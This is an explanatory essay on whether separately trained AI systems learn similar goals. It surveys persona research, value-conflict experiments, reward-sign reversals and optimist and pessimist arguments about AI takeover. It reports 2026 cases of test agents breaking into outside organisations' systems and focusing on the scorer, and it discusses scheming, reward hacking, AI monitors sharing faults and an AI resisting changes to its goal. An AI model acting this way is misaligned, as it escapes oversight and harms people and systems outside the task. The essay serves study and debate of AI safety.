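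The models were most alike when they only had to write. In their free time, they wrote 400 essays on whatever they liked, and another language model labelled 336 of them "contemplative". Memory and attention were the most common themes. But the models did different things when Wang and colleagues also gave them a computer and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Wang and colleagues cite a similar contrast in *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang and colleagues, 2026), where models stated almost identical values but often didn't act on them.

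### Differences between developers

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked directly for disagreement between models. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, so a model has to choose between doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice.

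Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and Claude 4 Opus rated how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. Over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios produced a significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 produced disagreement among most of them. Models from different companies differed clearly on most values. Claude models prioritised ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and the OpenAI models and Grok efficiency.

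Two models from the same company, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, also differed strongly in 21,953 scenarios, even though both are supposed to follow the same published rules. That count excludes near-duplicates, which Zhang and colleagues had removed. These figures don't measure how often models disagree in normal use, because the scenarios were designed to force a hard choice and many were rewritten to make it harder.

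Models can agree on the list of outcomes and still disagree in these scenarios, just as two people may both want less poverty but disagree about whether to write the paragraph for the board. Zhang and colleagues found the most disagreement where the developers' rules were ambiguous or contradicted each other. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, the training data leave several answers open in these cases, so the prior has more influence. If the prior were narrow, the models should still have agreed there. But the companies' post-training data also differ in ways that outsiders can't see, which could explain the disagreement even if the prior is narrow.

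The studies by Mazeika, Wang and Zhang and their colleagues compared finished products, so they don't separate chance differences between training runs from deliberate differences between companies. Training a single model repeatedly, as Mingard and colleagues did with their digit classifier, would be a cleaner test.

### The persona selection model

One explanation for both the similarities and the differences is that language models learn to play characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out this idea on a blog run by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and credit it to many earlier writers. A persona is a bundle of correlated traits that a language model can express as a character. The formal statement in *The persona selection model* has four steps:

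1. Pre-training teaches the network a distribution over personas. To continue a story or a forum discussion, it has to predict what the people in it know and want, so it learns to simulate real people, fictional villains, robots and many others.
2. Post-training provides evidence about one character, the Assistant. Each example pairs an input x with a response y. Personas that would probably respond to x with y gain weight, and the rest lose it.
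3. What remains is still a distribution, over versions of the Assistant. The content of a particular conversation narrows it further.
4. To predict how the system will behave, one asks what the Assistant, as the network represents it, would do.

The second step applies Bayes' rule to personas instead of goals. Researchers tested this kind of generalisation by training a model to use archaic names for birds. The model began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and claimed, for example, that the United States has 38 states. A simple calculation shows how such a narrow habit could spread. Suppose that nineteenth-century writers start with 0.1% of the weight and modern writers have the rest, and that a nineteenth-century writer would use the old name half the time and a modern writer once in a thousand times. One training example raises the weight on nineteenth-century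 writers to 33%, and a second independent example raises it to 99.6%. The model would then be likely to answer other questions as a nineteenth-century writer would, including how many states there are.

Marks and colleagues offer several other pieces of evidence. One model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. When researchers began a response for Claude Opus 4 with a line about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips. This is a stock example from writing about dangerous AI, and the model's post-training is very unlikely to have encouraged it. Researchers have also found that the same patterns of activity inside the networks represent a trait in the Assistant and in characters from the pre-training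 text. The theory also accounts for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model broadly harmful.

A commenter on *The persona selection model* objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, so the theory would also have fitted if the fine-tuned models had stayed well-meaning. A co-author replied that the code looked malicious, and the two disagreed about how malicious. The commenter conceded that the bird names are harder to explain both ways. Bayes' rule gives a firm prediction only if someone can estimate the initial weights and probabilities beforehand, and the two were disputing those numbers for insecure code.

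If the theory is right, models from different companies should have a lot in common, because they learn their characters from overlapping text and their developers all select for a helpful, knowledgeable and polite character. The resemblance may also grow over time. As *LLMs roleplay characters* points out, the first chatbots had no text about chatbots like themselves to learn from, whereas newer models have plenty, and some evidence suggests that they behave like the models described in that text. But each company can still refine the character in its own way, so the theory is compatible with the differences that Zhang and colleagues found.

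This would make the range of goals narrow by the standards of the counting argument, since most possible goals don't belong to any recognisable character. But the range would still be unsafe, because human writing includes cruel and vengeful characters.

### Goals outside the persona

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains. On one extreme view, the network is an alien agent that has its own goals and plays the Assistant as long as this is useful. Writers often picture such a network as a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster, wearing a mask. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. On an intermediate view, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas, for instance to keep users engaged, even if no single persona has that aim.

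An experiment with coin tosses rules out the simplest version of the operating-system view, in which the network still only predicts text. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's unfinished message, in which the user tosses a coin to decide between a task the model tends to choose and one it tends to avoid. In one example, where heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The bias toward the preferred task appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the model from before post-training typically gave the two sides about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected what the model wrote as the user. This could mean that the network itself has acquired those preferences, or only that the Assistant's traits leak into other text the network writes.

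Their greatest doubt is whether the theory will hold under heavier reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Networks became superhuman at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, without human examples, so their ability to pursue a goal can't have come from a persona. Language models start with a stock of personas, and adapting one is probably easier than building an agent from nothing. But longer training gives more opportunity to build one anyway, particularly if the tasks are unlike anything a human character would do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data. Marks and colleagues report that the theory seemed to predict behaviour as well as ever during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they think it could plausibly become much less useful.

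Reinforcement learning might also change the persona without replacing it. Another commenter on *The persona selection model* drew on the scenario *AI 2027*, in which training on long tasks gradually distorts an honest, helpful character. The meaning of "honest" shifts to permit convenient falsehoods, and aims that were once only means to an end, such as gathering resources, become ends in themselves. Many companies reward the same things, such as code that passes its tests, so their models could then converge on the goals of a fitness-seeker even if they started with quite different characters.

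### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured where the Assistant lies among the other characters a network can play. They used three models whose internal workings can be inspected: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answered 240 questions under five instructions per role, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the network's internal activity over the answers that stayed in character, which gave a vector, or long list of numbers. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these vectors varied most.

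The vectors have thousands of dimensions, but 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The main direction was much the same in all three models, and the roles' positions along it had a correlation above 0.92 between any two of them. Fantastical or theatrical roles such as bard and ghost were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The models were less alike on the second direction, and Gemma had almost nothing in common with the other two on the third.

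The models' default character, the Assistant, was near the far end of the main direction, just past most of the helpful professionals. It was somewhere in the middle on the other leading directions. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as a model's average activity as the default Assistant minus its average activity in the other roles. This axis pointed nearly the same way as the main direction.

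The axis seems to come largely from pre-training. Lu and colleagues took two models without post-training and pushed their activity towards the Assistant end. The models then described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The 0.92 figure for similarity between the three models is less conclusive than it looks, because all three played the same roles and answered the same questions. Directions between personas also account for only about 19% to 34% of the variation in a model's activity during ordinary chats.

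The finished models behaved differently when pushed away from the Assistant end. Qwen often claimed to be human and invented a birthplace and years of experience. Gemma more often took on non-human characters, and Llama took on human and non-human ones about equally. When pushed harder, Llama and Gemma became mystical and poetic. Models that are similar by default may therefore become different characters when something pushes them out of that state.

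Ordinary conversation can be enough to move a model away from the Assistant. In simulated chats of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. Models that had moved further from the Assistant were more likely to comply with a harmful request. The role also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon was more harmful. When Lu and colleagues kept activity along the axis from falling below a typical level, harmful responses to prompts designed to change the persona fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss of ability. Post-training therefore gives a model a default character but does not fix it firmly in place.

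### Unauthorised actions during tests in 2026

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions during tests, including breaking into the computer systems of outside organisations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated one of the OpenAI cases and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to have focused more on how the test's scorer worked than on stealing the answers. These cases do not establish that models from different laboratories have converged on a goal such as getting a high score, though they could suggest it.

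The way the tests were set up could also explain this behavior. They gave agents hacking tools, a target to attack and a score, and some of the barriers meant to contain the agents didn't work. A fitness-seeker would look for the scorer in that situation, but so might an agent playing the role of a keen hacker, or one that was trying to follow its instructions but misjudged the limits of the exercise.

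For illustration, suppose that 80% of agents would break out of such a test if all models shared the goal of scoring well, and 60% would if their goals varied. Breakouts at two laboratories would raise a 50% belief in the shared goal to only 64%. Hundreds of agents in the same incident add little evidence, because they were exchanging messages and didn't decide independently. Tests in which nothing went wrong also attract less attention, so the known cases are a biased sample.

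Stronger evidence would come from tests in which the possible goals lead to different actions, as they did in CoinRun once researchers moved the coin. For instance, if agents kept looking for the scorer when this couldn't improve their score, a simple desire for a high score would be a less likely explanation.

### What choices can show about a learned goal

A stable goal should affect what a model does as well as how it answers questions about its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first reproduced the main result of *Utility Engineering*: a fitted ranking predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit it. Then they asked the models to enter a competition by writing essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the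 model had ranked either high or low.

Promising a high-ranked outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work. Blinded judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since urging them to make an effort produced work that the judges preferred 76.8% of the time. They also didn't ignore outcomes altogether, because their work got worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful.

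The effect of harmful outcomes shows that even an imaginary sponsor can influence the models' work, so the rankings can't be fully defended by saying that the models had no reason to believe in the sponsor, though that may be true. Mazeika and colleagues do have some evidence for the rankings. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. However, naming an option is closer to the original test than working for one is.

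The form of a question also affects the values that models express. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that models expressed in short and in long answers, and *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that rewording moral dilemmas exposed inconsistencies that a single wording would have hidden. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models responded coherently to the economic content of their options, but irrelevant features, such as the order of the options, also affected their choices. Agreement or disagreement between two models may therefore reflect the test more than their goals.

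Behaviour can rule out some goals. An agent that ignores the coin when it is easy to reach isn't pursuing the coin, and a model that works no harder for its favourite outcomes isn't strongly motivated by them, at least in that setting. It is much harder to establish which goal a model does have, because a schemer and a sincere assistant would both give the answers their developers wanted. Many recent models can also tell when someone is testing them. None of these experiments offered a model a realistic chance of lasting power, which is when a difference between two goals would matter most.

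## Optimistic and pessimistic readings of a narrow range of goals

If separately trained AI systems tend to end up with similar goals, the range of goals is narrow, but those goals could be good or bad. Optimists expect them to be close to human values. Pessimists expect training to miss human values, and some worry that missing them narrowly could be worse than missing them by a lot.

### Width and position

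The width of a range is how much the learned goal varies between training runs, and its position is where the goals lie in relation to human values. Researchers can measure the width by repeating a training run and comparing the results, even if they don't know what the goal should have been. This comparison doesn't measure the range's position. If 100 CoinRun agents all learn to run right, the range is very narrow, but every agent has the wrong goal.

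The standard formula for squared error separates the two. Suppose that goals were points on a line, with the intended goal at h and the learned goal at x. The average squared distance between them would be

E[(x − h)²] = (E[x] − h)² + Var(x)

The first term on the right depends on the range's position and the second on its width. Suppose the intended goal, h, is 0. A broad range centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 10, has an average squared distance from h of 100. A narrow range centred on 10, with a standard deviation of 1, has an average squared distance of 101. The two ranges are about equally far from the intended goal on average, but the goals in the narrow range are nearly all wrong in the same way. Real goals don't lie on a line, and distance is a poor measure of harm, since a small error in a goal might cause more suffering than a large one.

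"Narrow" has another use in this debate. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls caring about people in the right way "a narrow target". The target is the set of goals that would be good enough, whereas the range is the set of goals that training is likely to produce. Training could hit a narrow target every time if the range fell entirely within it.

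### Why a narrow range might be reassuring

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who also criticised the counting argument, made an optimistic case in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes their comparison of training AI with raising children. Parents can't adjust a child's brain directly and must rely on examples, rewards and punishments, yet most children absorb their culture's values and become reasonably kind. Developers can shape a network more precisely, by changing all the numbers inside it to make the behaviour they want more likely.

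Byrnes thinks people's kindness comes largely from innate drives that evolution gave them, such as compassion, rather than from parenting, and nobody knows how to write these drives down. If he is right, the success of child-rearing is weak evidence about a system that starts without them.

Pope gives a more direct argument in a comment on Nate Soares's *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. He says human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions. As systems become more capable, he therefore expects developers to get an aligned AI before they get one that could destroy civilisation by itself. If he is right, the range of goals would be close to human values. It could also be narrow, since separate training runs would all tend to learn the easy things early.

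The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing judging with doing. He is disputing a claim in Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* that capabilities generalise better than alignment, meaning that an AI's skills will keep working in unfamiliar situations where its good behaviour breaks down. Millidge thinks that recognising a good outcome is much easier than bringing it about, for several reasons:

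- When developers train a language model on human ratings, they often use a reward model to predict those ratings. It can be as simple as one extra layer on top of the language model.
- Language models already judge ethical situations in a way that isn't obviously worse than people's judgement, because people discuss their values so much in the training text.
- Checking a proof is easier than finding one.
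- Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it.
- An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad. There is no equally simple rule for an AI that is unsure how to achieve something.

The last point holds only if the AI notices that it should be unsure. The critic in CoinRun kept giving high values to the end wall when the coin was elsewhere, so it would have rated running there highly. Millidge also admits that an AI trained to maximise a reward model's score may find outputs that the model wrongly scores highly, especially if the reward model is much weaker than the AI.

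A narrow range would also make safety testing more useful. Developers can test a finished system directly, but it would be better to learn about its goals before building it. A very large training run is too expensive to repeat many times, so they have to rehearse with smaller or earlier systems. As a hypothetical example, suppose a rehearsal produces a safe goal. If 95% of runs produce this goal, the final run probably will too. If each run produces one of 100 equally likely goals, the chance that the final run produces the same one is only 1%. With a narrow range, a correction that works in rehearsals is also more likely to work in the final run. If the system learns to run right in every rehearsal, developers can move the coin in some of the training levels and see whether the problem goes away.

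This assumes that the larger system has the same range of goals as the systems in the rehearsals. Greater ability might change the range, for instance once a system understands that it is in training. Belrose and Pope emphasise that researchers can reset an AI's memory and repeat an experiment exactly, which they can't do with people. Byrnes replies that this won't work as well for an AI that keeps learning while in use. Such an AI changes as it learns, so it is no longer quite the system that the researchers tested.

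### Why a narrow range might be alarming

Yudkowsky and Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on AI alignment for two decades. In their book they argue that humans will lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). MIRI's *The Problem* presents the institute's broader argument. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

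MIRI expects training to produce "unpredictable proxies" for whatever developers reward, and compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food instead of a desire to spread their genes. The taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* sets out the book's argument in steps. Current methods give an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training. The world such an AI would most want has almost no value by human standards. A superintelligent AI could take over and create that world, so it would.

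This argument is about where the range lies and doesn't require it to be narrow. People can fail to predict a goal that every training run would produce, so MIRI's word "unpredictable" doesn't imply a broad range. Evolution produced such a goal in the taste for sugar, which nearly everyone has. If training works like evolution, its range could be narrow and wrong, and repeating the run would produce the same wrong goal.

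Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that partly good values would lead to a partly good future. They argue that people will flourish only if their flourishing is part of the outcome the AI most prefers among those it can reach. An AI that valued beauty and curiosity, for instance, might fill the universe with beautiful, curious machines and leave no room for people. A range of goals close to human values could then be as bad for humanity as a range far from them.

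A future without value is better than one full of suffering. Pessimists about s-risks also worry that an AI with nearly human values may have a reason to create minds and then treat them terribly. A commenter on *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk* recommends Brian Tomasik's work on near misses and calls partial alignment "potentially an enormous concern" for this reason. On this view, training that moves the range of goals closer to human values could reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of vast suffering.

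### Knowing human values and caring about them

Soares says nobody disputes that a capable AI will be able to work out what humans want, but he doubts that it will care. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, he imagines people who breed squirrels to reproduce well and feel reassured because the squirrels haven't invented birth control. The squirrels aren't clever enough to invent it, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what cleverer squirrels would do. Humans understand that birth control reduces the number of their descendants and use it anyway.

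He also imagines an AI trained to think like the mathematician John von Neumann. It might reproduce von Neumann's habits of thought so well that it applied them to its own situation. It would then notice that it wasn't human and ask whether its motives matched those of the people using it. The same pattern of thought can lead to different actions in a mind with different motives.

Pope replied that Soares had misunderstood the argument, which was about how easily a network comes to act on human values. Each admitted he had only skimmed what the other wrote. Pope also rejects the comparison with evolution because he thinks evolution produced such mismatches for reasons that don't apply to machine learning. If he is right, neither the squirrels nor the taste for sugar is evidence about AI.

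Most of Millidge's reasons support the claim that AI will understand human values, which Soares already accepts. Millidge says he doesn't fully understand how developers would instil values in an agent that combines explicit planning with learned habits. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* makes a related objection. A preference for simple solutions does more to keep a network acting intelligently outside training than to keep it acting in line with human values. The main problem there isn't that the AI misunderstands what its supervisors want.

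Zhou and Ackerman found that language models worked no harder for outcomes they ranked highly, which gives some support to the distinction between knowing and caring. But the models did worse work for plainly harmful causes, so at least some of their values affected what they did.

The two sides also disagree about timing. Pope's view depends on AI systems caring about human values before they become dangerous, and continuing to care as they improve. Soares expects the systems' first real opportunity to overpower humanity to be a new kind of situation, which no earlier test can fully reproduce. Newton's mechanics passed many tests before it failed at very high energies, and physicists could then correct it. But if the first theory of how AI systems behave fails in this situation, people may not get a second chance. A narrow range of goals doesn't remove this danger, since all the systems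 might behave well until the same point and then fail together.

Carlsmith takes an intermediate position in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He agrees that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations, but points out that current systems already behave fairly well in many situations outside their training. If a tangle of strange drives produces this behaviour, then such drives don't always lead to bad behaviour. This gives him some comfort, though the behaviour of a system with no chance of taking over can't show what it would do if it had one.

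Byrnes worries instead that Belrose and Pope's optimism may apply only to AI trained much like the language models of 2023, which learned mainly by predicting human text. He expects the most powerful systems to learn more like a brain, from reward and while in use, and argues that this kind of training would need a separate case for optimism. Developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning, which makes his objection more relevant even to language models. There may therefore be several ranges of goals, one for each kind of training, so a reassuring result for one kind is little evidence about the others.

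Even an easy method of control would help only if people used it. Byrnes expects some people to build AI systems with strong goals of their own, whether to make money, win a war or see what happens. Careful training would still produce the same range of goals, but the world would also contain systems with goals outside that range.

### Correlated failure

Copies of a single model share its faults however broad the range of goals is, because they are the same network. If the range is narrow, systems that developers train separately also share faults. These could include a rival company's model, the next version of the same model, or an AI meant to monitor others.

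Suppose each of five AI systems has a 30% chance of having a dangerous goal. If their goals are independent, the chance that all five are dangerous is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If they all have the same goal, the chance is 30%. If there is a 50% chance that all five share a goal and a 50% chance that their goals are independent, the chance is about 15%.

The shared goal is much worse if one safe system would be enough to stop the others. But if one dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe, independent goals are worse, because the chance that at least one of the five systems is dangerous is 83%, compared with 30% if they all share a goal. The average number of dangerous systems is 1.5 in both cases, so the correlation affects only whether the failures occur together. Optimists can add that shared faults are easier to investigate, because developers who find one know what to look for in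 the other systems.

Training practices could also create correlations between models. Companies often train a cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a method called distillation. Zershaaneh Qureshi's interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans describes how unwanted traits could pass to the student in subtle patterns even after developers have removed visibly bad outputs. But a trait may appear in one student and not in another, so a shared teacher doesn't guarantee that every model will fail.

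Similar goals don't always make AI systems allies either. Two AIs that both want to maximise the number of paperclips want the same thing, but two that each want their own reward may compete. Developers could therefore reward one fitness-seeker for monitoring another, as long as they offered it more than the monitored AI could.

### A worked comparison

This example uses invented probabilities to compare the expected suffering from two ranges of goals. In the broad range, training nearly always produces an indifferent goal, but the goal varies between runs. One run might produce an AI that aims to make paperclips, and another an AI that aims to make staples. The narrow range lies near human values.

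| Range | Aligned | Indifferent | Near-miss or malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1% | 98.9% | 0.1% |
| Narrow, near human values | 70% | 25% | 5% |

Moving from the broad range to the narrow one reduces the chance of misalignment from 99% to 30%. It also makes a near-miss or malicious goal 50 times likelier. Suppose that an aligned AI causes no suffering, an indifferent AI causes 1 unit on average, and a near-miss or malicious AI causes R units. Adding up probability times suffering, as before, gives 0.989 + 0.001R for the broad range and 0.25 + 0.05R for the narrow one. The narrow range has more expected suffering if

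R > (0.989 − 0.25) / (0.05 − 0.001) ≈ 15

If near-miss and malicious goals are 10 times as bad as indifferent ones, the narrow range is better, with 0.75 units against about 1. If they are 100 times as bad, it is worse, with 5.25 units against 1.09. People who agree about the range of goals can therefore disagree about whether it is good news if their estimates of R differ.

R is a ratio, so it also depends on how much suffering an indifferent AI causes. If such an AI would build almost nothing that can feel, R could be very large even if a near miss caused only a moderate amount of suffering. The threshold also depends on the assumption that aligned AI causes no suffering. If aligned AI caused half a unit, perhaps because its designers didn't care about digital minds, the threshold would fall from 15 to about 8.

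Developers could keep most of the benefit of the narrow range by making its worst goals rarer. If they reduced near-miss and malicious goals from 5% to 0.5% by replacing them with aligned goals, the threshold would rise from 15 to about 185. A test that checks only whether most runs are aligned could miss this improvement, because the aligned share would rise only from 70% to 74.5%.

Now suppose that 95% of training runs produce a fitness-seeker, 4.9% produce an aligned AI and 0.1% produce a near-miss or malicious AI. A pure fitness-seeker counts as indifferent here. This range is narrow, but its expected suffering, 0.95 + 0.001R, is almost the same as for the broad range. It is lower than for the narrow range near human values when R exceeds about 14. If developers could keep fitness-seekers satisfied and under control, each fitness-seeker would probably cause less than 1 unit of suffering,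 and the expected total would be lower still.

But if one fitness-seeker in 50 adopts a malicious goal or ends up serving someone who has one, the chance of a near-miss or malicious goal being in charge rises from 0.1% to 2%, and expected suffering becomes 0.931 + 0.02R. That is worse than the broad range once R exceeds about 3.

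## Goals that are almost right

How good it is for an AI's goals to be close to human values depends partly on how much suffering a near miss would cause. Brian Tomasik argues in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, that a near miss could cause far more suffering than an indifferent goal. A paperclip maximiser's goal, for instance, doesn't include creating minds, but an AI that has learned most of what humans value may try to fill the universe with people, animals or similar beings. If it is slightly wrong about what makes their lives good, it could create enormous numbers of them in terrible conditions.

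### The flipped sign and the misconfigured minds

In the first of Tomasik's two examples, SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect representation of V, a function that measures how good an outcome is by human standards. Humans tell the AI to maximise V, but an error reverses the sign and it maximises −V. The AI therefore ranks all outcomes in reverse order and would try to bring about the one that humans would rank last, which Tomasik expects to be galaxies full of torment.

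In the second example, MisconfiguredMinds, humans ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. The AI tries, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the brains it builds are abnormal. The universe fills with minds that have depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

SignFlip is much worse because the AI searches for the most intense suffering it can produce. In MisconfiguredMinds the suffering is an accident, and the AI gains nothing by making it more severe. But SignFlip is also less likely, because the AI needs an accurate V and the ability to pursue it, and the error has to reverse V without damaging it. Designers can also guard against a reversal, for instance by using error-correcting memory or by having separate teams specify V independently. MisconfiguredMinds requires only a mistake about a complicated concept, and the mistake might not be obvious until the minds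 exist. Even so, Tomasik calls it only "slightly more realistic" and thinks both examples are too simple.

In SignFlip, the more accurately people specify their values, the worse the outcome. If campaigners persuade humanity to care about insects, a flipped AI will torment insects too. Concern for animals might also make MisconfiguredMinds worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by a crude estimate an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Anyone who gives a cow's suffering more than 1/28 the weight of a human's would then consider a universe of badly made cows worse than one of badly made humans.

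People sometimes produce near misses without AI. Some Buddhists free captive animals as an act of compassion, and Tomasik cites reports that hunters trap birds to sell for release, wait for the buyers to free them, and trap them again. The hunters would have no reason to do this if the buyers didn't care about animals.

### OpenAI's reversed reward

A reversed sign has already caused a real AI system to optimise for the wrong thing. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how they trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on several writing tasks, one of which was to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. They first trained a reward model on people's choices between possible continuations, and then trained GPT-2 to maximise

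R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the passage, y is the continuation and r is the reward model's score. The second term penalizes drifting away from ordinary text. It compares the probability of the continuation under the model in training, π, with its probability under the original model, ρ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model wrote nonsense that the reward model scored highly.

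A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, because reversing the whole of R turns the penalty into a bonus for unnatural text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues do not give the faulty code, but the simplest reading is that the penalty was reversed twice and r only once:

−{r(x, y) + β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]} = −r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

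*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* gives the same interpretation of the incident, that the model was now trying to get the lowest score it could while still writing natural English.

Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the best possible policy helps explain why the text stayed fluent. Under the intended reward, that policy gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y|x)e^(r/β), where ρ(y|x) is the probability the original model gave it. The bug changes this to ρ(y|x)e^(−r/β), so the original model's probabilities still count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 0.5 and that one in a thousand of the original model's continuations is sexually explicit. If the reward model scores explicit text at −6 and everything else at 0, the bug multiplies the weight of explicit text by e^12, or about 163,000, and explicit text makes up 99.4% of the output. A string of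 gibberish that also scored −6 would remain very rare if the original model gave it a probability of 10^−20.

The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit content as strongly negative. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the passage it was continuing. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to halt training, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop the production line.

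Ziegler and colleagues called the output "maximally bad", but it was bad only by the standards of a reward model that judged short pieces of fiction. It was also an outer alignment failure, since the model did what the faulty training objective rewarded. It matters for inner misalignment because a system trained on what people like can also learn what they dislike, and can aim for that if something reverses its goal. A programmer can't accidentally reverse a learned goal by deleting a minus sign, so such a reversal would need another cause. Some language models become malicious after fine-tuning on bad examples, but this probably has more to do with the characters they have learned from human text than with a reversed goal.

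Later examples are less direct. A company that used machine learning to look for new drugs deliberately reversed its software's treatment of toxicity to see what would happen. Within six hours, the software had proposed a known chemical weapon and many other molecules that it predicted to be deadlier. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Advantage Sign Robustness* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) considers accidental reversals on a much smaller scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a response's "advantage" is roughly how much better it scores than expected. If an error in the reward model gives a bad response a positive advantage, training makes that response more likely. Ono and colleagues assume that such flips often cause reward hacking, where a model's score rises but the quality of its work doesn't, and they calculate how small a change to the reward model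 could flip a sign. These flips affect single training updates and don't reverse the overall objective.

### Goals that leave something out

A goal can also cause great harm by omitting something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes that people value. The AI's goal, or proxy, includes only some of them, and resources are too limited for the AI to increase every attribute at once.

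One of their examples is a website that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The total value is A + B + C + D, and limited resources require that A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. The designers tell the AI to maximise only A and B, which are easier to measure. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration, with no attribute allowed to fall below zero.

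| Stage | A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy (A + B) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The AI's work helps at first, because the site starts with too little revenue and engagement. After the halfway point, each gain in the proxy does more harm than good, and the site ends up worse than it started. Someone who checked only the early results would think the proxy was good.

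Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in some conditions the loss has no limit. Whatever the starting point, an AI that keeps optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push the total value below any level one cares to name. The result depends on several assumptions:

- More of any attribute is always better, and always uses up resources.
- If one pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. This tends to be true when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less and less compared with its cost.
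- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh all the gains elsewhere.
- The AI continues to optimise without limit, and nobody changes its proxy.

The third assumption determines whether the outcome is disappointing or full of suffering. An AI whose goal omits variety may at worst produce a dull world, but one whose goal omits freedom from pain could produce something much worse than an empty universe. However, the AI will sacrifice an omitted attribute only if this frees resources for the proxy. If minds that never suffer are as useful as minds that do and need no more resources, the first assumption is false for freedom from pain, and the theorem gives no reason to expect suffering.

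Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is for the AI, if it can, to keep every attribute omitted from the proxy at its present level, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. The second is for people to update the proxy regularly so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at the time. Updates help only if the AI doesn't change the world too quickly, doesn't waste resources, and lets people change its goal. An inner misaligned AI that was protecting its goal might not allow that change.

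### Means valued as ends

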